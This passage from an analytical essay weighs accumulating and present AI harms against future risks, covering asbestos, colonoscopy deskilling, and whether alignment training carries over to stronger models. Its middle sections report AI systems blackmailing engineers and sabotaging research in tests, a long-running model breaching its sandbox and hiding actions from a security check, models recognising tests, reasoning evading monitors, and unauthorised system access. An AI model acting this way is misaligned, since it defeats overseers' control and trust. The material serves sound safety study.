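If people could instead repair the damage within a year, the chance of living with it in year 30 would still be about 1%. The yearly risk is the same in both cases, but the chance of living with the damage grows over time only when the damage can't be repaired.

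The same calculation can estimate the benefit of starting early. A measure that halves the 1% yearly chance from the beginning cuts the 30-year risk from 26% to 14%, while one that starts after 15 years cuts it only to about 20%. The comparison assumes that the early measure works as well as the late one, which Ord's point about nearsightedness makes doubtful. The 1% is also invented. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the 30-year risk would be only 3% without any measure.

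A second calculation covers accumulation. Suppose a harm grows by 30% a year, and the remedy takes five years to develop and has no effect until it is finished. In five years the harm will multiply by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. To keep it below the highest level that society is willing to tolerate, work must start when the harm has reached:

1 / 1.3⁵ ≈ 27% of that level

At that point the problem looks fairly small, and anyone who proposes an expensive remedy will seem to be exaggerating. If officials then argue for two years before starting, they need to have begun the argument at 16%. The starting point depends heavily on the growth rate and on the lead time:

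| Yearly growth of the harm | Remedy takes 2 years | Remedy takes 5 years | Remedy takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 62% | 39% |
| 30% | 59% | 27% | 7% |
| 100% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

Waiting until the problem is obvious works well when a harm grows slowly and has a quick remedy. The case for acting early is strong only towards the bottom right of the table, where the evidence dilemma is also worst because the harm is still tiny when work has to begin. Many small harms also stop growing by themselves, so extrapolating every 30% rise would mean preparing for many disasters that never happen.

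### A measured loss of skill

Few researchers have measured a slow harm from AI directly. One of the best-known attempts is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It examined whether doctors who regularly use AI to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, get worse at finding them without it.

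In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a larger trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before it arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

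Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The main weakness is that the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill.

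Consistent with that explanation, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their unaided rate before it arrived. Yet in 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggested instead that such trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. The Polish data cannot show which explanation is right.

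There are other reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cited a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring.

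Unaided detection probably did fall in these clinics, but the evidence that AI caused the drop is much weaker. Doctors and managers could see the drop only because the software was repeatedly switched off during the trial. A hospital that left it on every day would have no unaided results for comparison, and might discover a loss of skill only when the software failed. The study does not show lock-in, since Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether the doctors would regain their skill after a period without AI. Retraining should be possible as long as some doctors keep the skill and can teach it.

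### A century of warnings about asbestos

Long delays are easier to study in older technologies. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), traces the warnings about the mineral back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the claim. The same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

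A British government study of 363 workers in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more and in none of those employed for less than four. Britain introduced dust controls for parts of the manufacturing process in 1931, but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. It adopted a full ban on asbestos in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

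Asbestos diseases develop so slowly that the evidence was always out of date. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after the first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Workers who fell ill had therefore breathed the dust in factories decades earlier. Employers could say that conditions had improved and that the new dust levels were probably safe, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI developers could give a similar answer to a five-year study of how chatbots affect teenagers, because they would have replaced the models it studied several times by the time it was published.

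Gee and Greenberg cite Heerings's 1999 estimate, made for Greenpeace Netherlands, of how many people an earlier asbestos ban would have saved. If the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted that it caused mesothelioma, instead of in 1993, they would have spared some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation and the exact figure is open to dispute, but with a delay of 40 years between exposure and disease, a ban that comes 28 years late is bound to lead to many deaths.

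Asbestos, however, gives only mixed support to the argument for preparing early. Many American oil refineries already used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. Governments were slow to act mainly because of industry pressure, weak enforcement and a habit of treating missing evidence as reassurance, not because a remedy took a century to develop. Deane was also reporting injuries that workers already had, not forecasting them. People who want present harms to come first can therefore cite asbestos at least as easily as people who worry about more capable AI.

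### How often early warnings are wrong

In every case in the 2001 report, people ignored a warning that turned out to be right, so the report could not show how often warnings are wrong. The agency's 2013 sequel tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and checked each against later science. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions related to saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation. The four mistakes mostly cost money, but the swine flu response also caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

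Hansen and Tickner's count does not fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They called a regulation a mistake only if they were highly confident that the activity was harmless, so a costly rule against a doubtful risk did not qualify. They also excluded scares on which regulators never acted, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, although a scare can do damage without any regulation. And their figure of four out of 88 is the share of complaints about over-regulation that held up. Nobody has counted the share of precautionary rules that proved unnecessary.

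The harm a mistake does also depends on the remedy. Having a few doctors regularly work without AI takes little effort, and would be worth doing even if the Polish result turned out to be a fluke. Halting AI development because of a trend that later levelled off would do far more harm than an unnecessary restriction on a sweetener.

### Whether slow harms leave time to correct them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they expect society to have time to adapt. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but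 it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Most programs used in high-stakes decisions to predict people's behaviour, such as who will reoffend, still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

If AI spreads at this pace, courts, regulators and employers can learn from early failures before it is widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with unexpected developments, instead of restricting AI based on forecasts. They first proposed it mainly for possible catastrophes. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said they should have made clearer that it also matters for more diffuse risks.

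The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The 2024 figures are now old, and AI companies look like an exception to slow adoption. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research suggests that this important industry has reorganised its work very quickly, though hospitals and courts may still take decades to do so.

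Slow change does not guarantee that harms will be corrected, though, even when a country has a century to act, as Britain did with asbestos. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a harder case. It is difficult to prove that a product caused a particular harm, competition with TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to present similar difficulties.

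According to the reply based on lock-in, extra years help only if the people who would correct the problem still have the power and skill to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that weakens some of the main means people have used to correct institutions, including strikes, consumer pressure and a government's need for its citizens. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and value lock-in, in which one period's moral and political views become permanent.

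Much therefore depends on whether a harm damages the means of repairing it. If hiring software is biased, a court can still order the employer to drop it. A hospital whose doctors have lost a skill can still hire teachers from elsewhere, unless every hospital has made the same change. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes would be much harder to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the many harms that leave the means of repair intact. The lock-in argument about such a government is plausible but has no direct evidence, because AI has not put any state in that position.

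Resilience also takes time to build, since it involves training inspectors and maintaining systems that work without AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* defends resilience as an alternative to drastic controls but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

### Where present harms and future risks meet

Risks that build up slowly are partly present harms and partly long-term ones. Kasirzadeh recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google to speak about AI's dangers, described Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics as not "existentially serious". That distinction is too sharp if smaller harms can accumulate into severe ones. For example, using a cloned voice to trick a family out of its savings is a present harm, but a great many such frauds could create a society in which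 nobody can trust a phone call or a recording, and that society would struggle to organise in an emergency.

Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at similar concerns from the sceptical side. They think bias, inequality, the concentration of power and the loss of social trust deserve far more attention than an AI takeover, and say this roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. They differ from Kasirzadeh in considering these risks unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious. Both positions support tracking whether a present harm is growing, spreading to new institutions or becoming harder to reverse. Company safety frameworks mostly concern the dangerous capabilities of a single model and tend to leave out such trends.

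Kasirzadeh accepts that not every present harm is the start of something larger. A wrongful arrest based on faulty face recognition deserves a remedy whether or not it contributes to a later collapse, and people who work on such cases should not have to predict a catastrophe to get funding.

The two kinds of risk can also call for conflicting remedies. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, and many separate bodies to watch for accumulating harm in their own sectors and share what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor object to central control. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and political influence, which is one of the slow harms they fear most.

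## Whether safety practice on weaker systems carries over to stronger ones

Early work to prevent a severe harm is largely wasted if it doesn't carry over to the systems that cause it. How much is likely to carry over depends partly on whether AI improves in small steps or large jumps.

### Two views of progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can match people at all mental work. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly becomes powerful enough to change the world. Earlier, weaker systems reveal little about that one, so developers can only practise for it by treating weak models with far more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful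 systems, and developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one.

OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second. It now favours iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what it learns from each one to make the next safer.

OpenAI's example of the older approach was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared that people would use it maliciously, so it withheld the full model and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model that November. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

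Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 release, objected to the company's account of it. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. None of that caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. Brundage worried that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to hold back a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

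Brundage's description fits the events better than OpenAI's, since releasing a model in stages is a way of learning from it. The harmless outcome also doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, pointed out that critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. OpenAI could not have taken it back. The staged release let OpenAI test whether GPT-2 was harmless while it could still hold back the full model.

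OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This gave OpenAI a good reason to value release as a source of information, since preparing for imagined threats can leave a company unprepared for the misuse that actually occurs.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI would always do this. Even if progress is continuous over a decade, a single release can differ enough from the last one that existing safeguards fail. OpenAI itself called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

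### Why Anthropic wanted to study frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable systems. Large models can differ in kind from small ones, with abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably. Some safety methods work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, which is pointless if they can't argue well. Researchers also need to see how each method's performance changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models.

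This argument supports early work less than it may seem to. If researchers cannot test debate on small models, they could not have made much progress on it by starting when they had only small models. That fits Ord's guess that specific technical research is worth much less when the systems it concerns are far off. Anthropic's reasoning favours working on the best models available, before dangerous ones exist, over working on far weaker ones. It also suits a company that sells frontier models, although Anthropic acknowledged that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

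Anthropic expected some faults of existing models, such as bias, dishonesty and flattery, to resemble the problems of human-level AI. But it warned that the same solutions might not always work. Some problems might appear only when AI systems can understand their own situation, deceive people successfully or devise strategies that people cannot follow. In the most pessimistic of the three scenarios Anthropic considered, the evidence might look reassuring until very powerful systems existed, so people could learn almost nothing about the danger from success on weaker models.

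### From human feedback to written principles

Training on human feedback has one of the longest records of any alignment method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better attempt, about 900 times in all. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the robot practised until its movements scored well on that model.

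OpenAI later used the same idea on language models. A model like GPT-3 first learns to continue text, so if someone gives it a question it may simply add more questions. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, in three stages:

1. People wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked different answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
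3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary language model 100 times its size. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used for GPT-3's initial training.

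Training a model with human feedback depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who cannot find the flaws in a large computer program may reward code that only looks correct, and a model may learn to give answers that people want to hear. In an OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when they had the model's own criticisms to help them.

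Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, used AI for more of the judging. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written set of principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model to produce answers like the rewritten ones. Next, an AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers train the reward model on these choices instead of human judgements about harmfulness, and it then scores the language model's answers much as before. Anthropic said this work would not have been possible without the earlier work on human feedback.

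An approach that researchers tried on a simulated robot in 2017 still supplied much of the method for training chatbots five years later. This is strong evidence that safety work can carry over to stronger systems, but the method had to change. Its weak point was the human judge, whom developers had to keep finding ways to support or replace as the tasks got harder. Customers also preferred the models it produced, which gave companies a commercial reason to keep improving it. A safety method that made models slower or less helpful might not have received the same attention.

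OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI. In 2022 it warned that if AI development went through a major discontinuity, most lessons from aligning models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

### What carried over in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the safety training Anthropic had given its Claude models was sufficient for chatbots but not for agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. The paper investigated why earlier models had behaved badly in fictional tests where a model could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chats without tools.

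The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. A quite different kind of example, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked with far less data.

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
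|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% |

The models in the last two rows scored nearly the same on this test but differed on a broader audit of their behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in situations the training had not covered, while the model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall misbehaviour category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas resembling the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training of this kind can improve the test result without removing most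 of the misbehaviour the test is meant to detect.

To produce the advice examples, Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The step closely resembles the self-correction in Constitutional AI, so part of the older method was still very useful. But the reward model from earlier human-feedback training was worse than a simple AI judge for choosing which examples to train on. The researchers thought the reward model was poor at judging how an agent should behave.

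Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In a separate experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects not used in training, and the gains held when people tried to undermine them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had previously trained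 on different documents about how they should behave. A developer who repeats last year's alignment training on a new model may therefore get a different result.

Most of these findings concern whether safety practice carries over from one situation to another. The case for preparing early also depends on it carrying over from weaker models to stronger ones, and there is less evidence for that. Anthropic has used Kutasov and colleagues' methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the researchers said they had no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. They also did not think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

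Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested more directly whether safety training carries over to larger models. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents used. That's encouraging for an upgrade of that size, but some upgrades are much larger. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Researchers also already knew how to measure the failures in the study.

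Jack Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. Lindsey stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, so it carries less weight than a controlled experiment. But it came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, from people at the same company who were studying newer models.

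The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey's statement is about what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues' best results show that alignment training can carry over well. They tried many kinds of training, and the most obvious one barely worked even on dilemmas much like its own examples. Their failed attempts are consistent with Lindsey's statement. Developers cannot yet tell in advance which training will carry over, so they have to check each time.

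### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and that they saw failures the company's existing tests had missed. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry before the staff began using it.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, and then posted the results publicly. In another, it hid its actions from a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers. Many of OpenAI's safeguards judged one action at a time, so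 they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examined the whole course of the work and could pause it and alert the user. Users also got a clearer view of what the model had done.

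OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. However, OpenAI gave no overall detection rate, and it evaluated the safeguards itself. Tests built from known failures also provide little evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

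Supporters of iterative deployment can cite this case because limited use exposed a problem that earlier testing had missed, and OpenAI dealt with it before giving more people access. Supporters of early preparation can add that OpenAI could pause the model quickly only because it had already limited access and set up monitoring.

People who doubt that safety practice carries over have an equally strong case. The old safeguards suited models that gave up easily. The new model's persistence made it valuable but also made those safeguards inadequate, and OpenAI learned this only after the model had broken its limits. The repairs may not have been enough for later models either, since the company paused training in September after a research model gained limited internet access.

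The damage was small, which made it possible to learn from the failure. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the model's technique and used it in their own work. The technique was a harmless way to train a small language model faster. If a model released something dangerous, pausing the model afterwards would be much less useful.

### Why a method may stop working

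Some problems can't appear until a model has the ability that causes them. If a model gives up after one failed attempt, testers can't see what it would do after an hour of trying. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure in frontier models a year after the blackmail tests, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so fixing the blackmail problem had not fixed all the others.

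Mowshowitz argued that a single new ability in an AI system could both defeat a safety method and make its failure more harmful. If so, a long record of minor failures would be a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had simply realised when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is that the model had trained on similar dilemmas. Both could be true, because such training could also make tests easier to recognise. Either way, the score was a poor guide to how the model would behave in other situations.

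Reading a model's written reasoning is another method that may work less well on stronger models. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only the text will probably miss more. Lindsey's team is developing ways to examine a model's internal activity directly. Its research on earlier models may help, but nobody yet knows how well those techniques will work on much stronger ones.

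A rising safety score can also give the false impression that a safety method carries over to stronger models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Scores on several popular tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, correlated strongly with capability. A developer who applies an old safety method to a more capable model could therefore credit the method for a better score, even though the new model would have scored better without it.

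Researchers have since tried to separate safety from capability. MASK, a test that Ren and others published in 2025, establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it will say something else under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Chen and colleagues trained existing models to behave better while largely preserving their general ability, so greater capability cannot easily explain the improvement.

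Researchers sometimes foresee how a method will fail. In *The Checklist* (2024), Samuel Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, predicted that models would learn to recognise tests and that monitors would have to examine many actions together. Both predictions held up well, but OpenAI strengthened its monitoring of long tasks only after its model had exposed a gap in it.

Success in aligning current models is weak evidence about stronger ones, even for people who think current models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) called most language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

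### Habits that outlast methods

Technical methods have to fit the systems they control, but habits such as limiting access at first, reporting incidents and being ready to stop depend less on how a model works. OpenAI used staged access for GPT-2 in 2019 and for its long-running model in 2026, although the later model was far more capable and had very different safeguards.

The habit of retesting can make up for some of the weakness of individual methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model has a 10% chance of defeating a particular safeguard. If nobody checks, the chance that it still works after five new models is:

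0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Now suppose that the developer tests the safeguard on every new model, catches 80% of failures and repairs them. The chance of an unnoticed failure is then 2% for each model, and the chance of at least one in five models is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

If models become better at recognising tests and the developer catches only 40% of failures, that chance rises to about 27%. Retesting still helps, but it becomes less useful if the tests stop detecting failures. The calculation also assumes that a failure does little harm before someone repairs it.

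Bowman argued for developing such habits early because a good test takes many attempts, though tests for much stronger models will seem premature when researchers first write them. He wanted developers to have strong tests for each new level of danger before their models reached it. If the first versions turn out to be wrong, the same researchers can revise them as they learn more.

Incident reporting has also continued as models have become stronger, with more mixed results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online. The models were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, and in some cases a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated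 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in the safety documents for earlier models but had not yet found a reliable fix.

Developers' readiness to stop has had fewer hard tests. Pausing a model that only some employees use is much easier than withdrawing a product that millions of customers pay for. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment was a good strategy only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop. He also thought they could be bolder with a model they controlled than with one they had published for anyone to copy, because they would have better options if something went wrong.

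The evidence that these habits last is stronger than the evidence that any particular alignment method does. The main exception is human feedback, which lasted but was repeatedly modified. But the evidence for habits comes from a few cases, mostly as the companies described them, and a habit can last without being enough to prevent harm. It can also weaken when it becomes expensive. Nolan noted that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment, and Trager thought the company might be preparing to justify departures from its earlier standards.

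Developers can practise for severe future risks by responding to present harms. A company needs much the same habits to investigate how its chatbot harmed a vulnerable user, publish its findings and withdraw the feature responsible.

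## The case for putting present harms first

Dealing with present harms may be good practice for worse ones, but many people who work on present harms think they should come first for their own sake. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but objected that it addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

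### Harms that people can count

The simplest argument for starting with present harms is that nobody has to forecast them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that experts had warned for many years about AI's existing risks, which were "real and here now". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the AI researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

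People working on present harms can also find out whether they are succeeding. A city that forbids its police to arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone can count wrongful arrests before and after the change. Someone who trains today's models in the hope of making much stronger ones safe may wait ten years for a result. If no disaster follows, they may never learn whether their work prevented one or the danger never existed.

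But we can know that a harm exists without knowing how large it is or how much of it extra work would prevent. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher recommended ordinary risk management, which ranks dangers by both likelihood and impact. They tentatively classed discrimination as extremely likely but with less impact than extinction, and runaway AI as unlikely but with a very high impact. They compared society to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that could end its whole business.

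That is a good answer to anyone who wants no work on future risks. But it doesn't help decide how to divide a budget, and the AI researcher Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, pointed out that research funding and attention are limited.

The difference in feedback between present and future harms is also smaller than it first appears. Researchers can learn something about future dangers by testing current models, although the results are less reliable when a model recognises the test. And some present harms are hard to see. Asbestos workers fell ill decades after breathing the dust, and the company that sells a chatbot often holds the evidence about its effects.

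### What people already harmed are owed

Another argument is about justice. If a company's product injures someone, that person's claim against the company does not weaken because the same money could prevent more injuries elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Gebru and colleagues wanted to give a say in AI policy to the people most affected, including immigrants whom governments track with automated border systems and workers traumatised by filtering AI models' output.

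In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a philosophical argument for this position. They accept that long-term risks matter but object to weighing everything by expected numbers of victims. They favour a view on which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and on that view adding up victims leaves out something important whatever the numbers are.

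This is a strong reason for courts and regulators to act on harms that have already happened. It is a weaker guide for a charity or research council deciding what to prevent next, because the duty to make amends falls mainly on whoever caused the injury. Prevention always helps people who can't yet be identified. Nobody knows today who the police would wrongly arrest next or who would die in an AI disaster in 2032, and both are probably alive now.

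### Character.AI and the deaths of young users

Character.AI is a service where people chat with bots modelled on celebrities, fictional characters or their own inventions. Two former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and within little more than a year it reported a valuation of $1 billion.

In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to the service's chatbots, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that autumn. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children engaged. She said one had posed as her son's romantic partner, engaged him in sexual role play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the platform had no way to protect him or alert an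 adult. Other families brought similar cases.

In May 2025 a federal court allowed Garcia's product-liability claims to proceed. The law firm Winston & Strawn explained that the court treated the app as a product when the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas it expressed. The company agreed in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. The settlement meant there was no verdict on her allegations about the cause of her son's death.

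The case supports much of what people say about present harms. The families could name who had suffered and which features they blamed. After they sued, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources, and about a year after Garcia's lawsuit it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. But the harm was hard to measure. Garcia testified that the company had kept her from seeing her son's last messages, calling them trade secrets. The lawsuits also don't establish how many other young users the chatbots harmed, or how much the changes helped.

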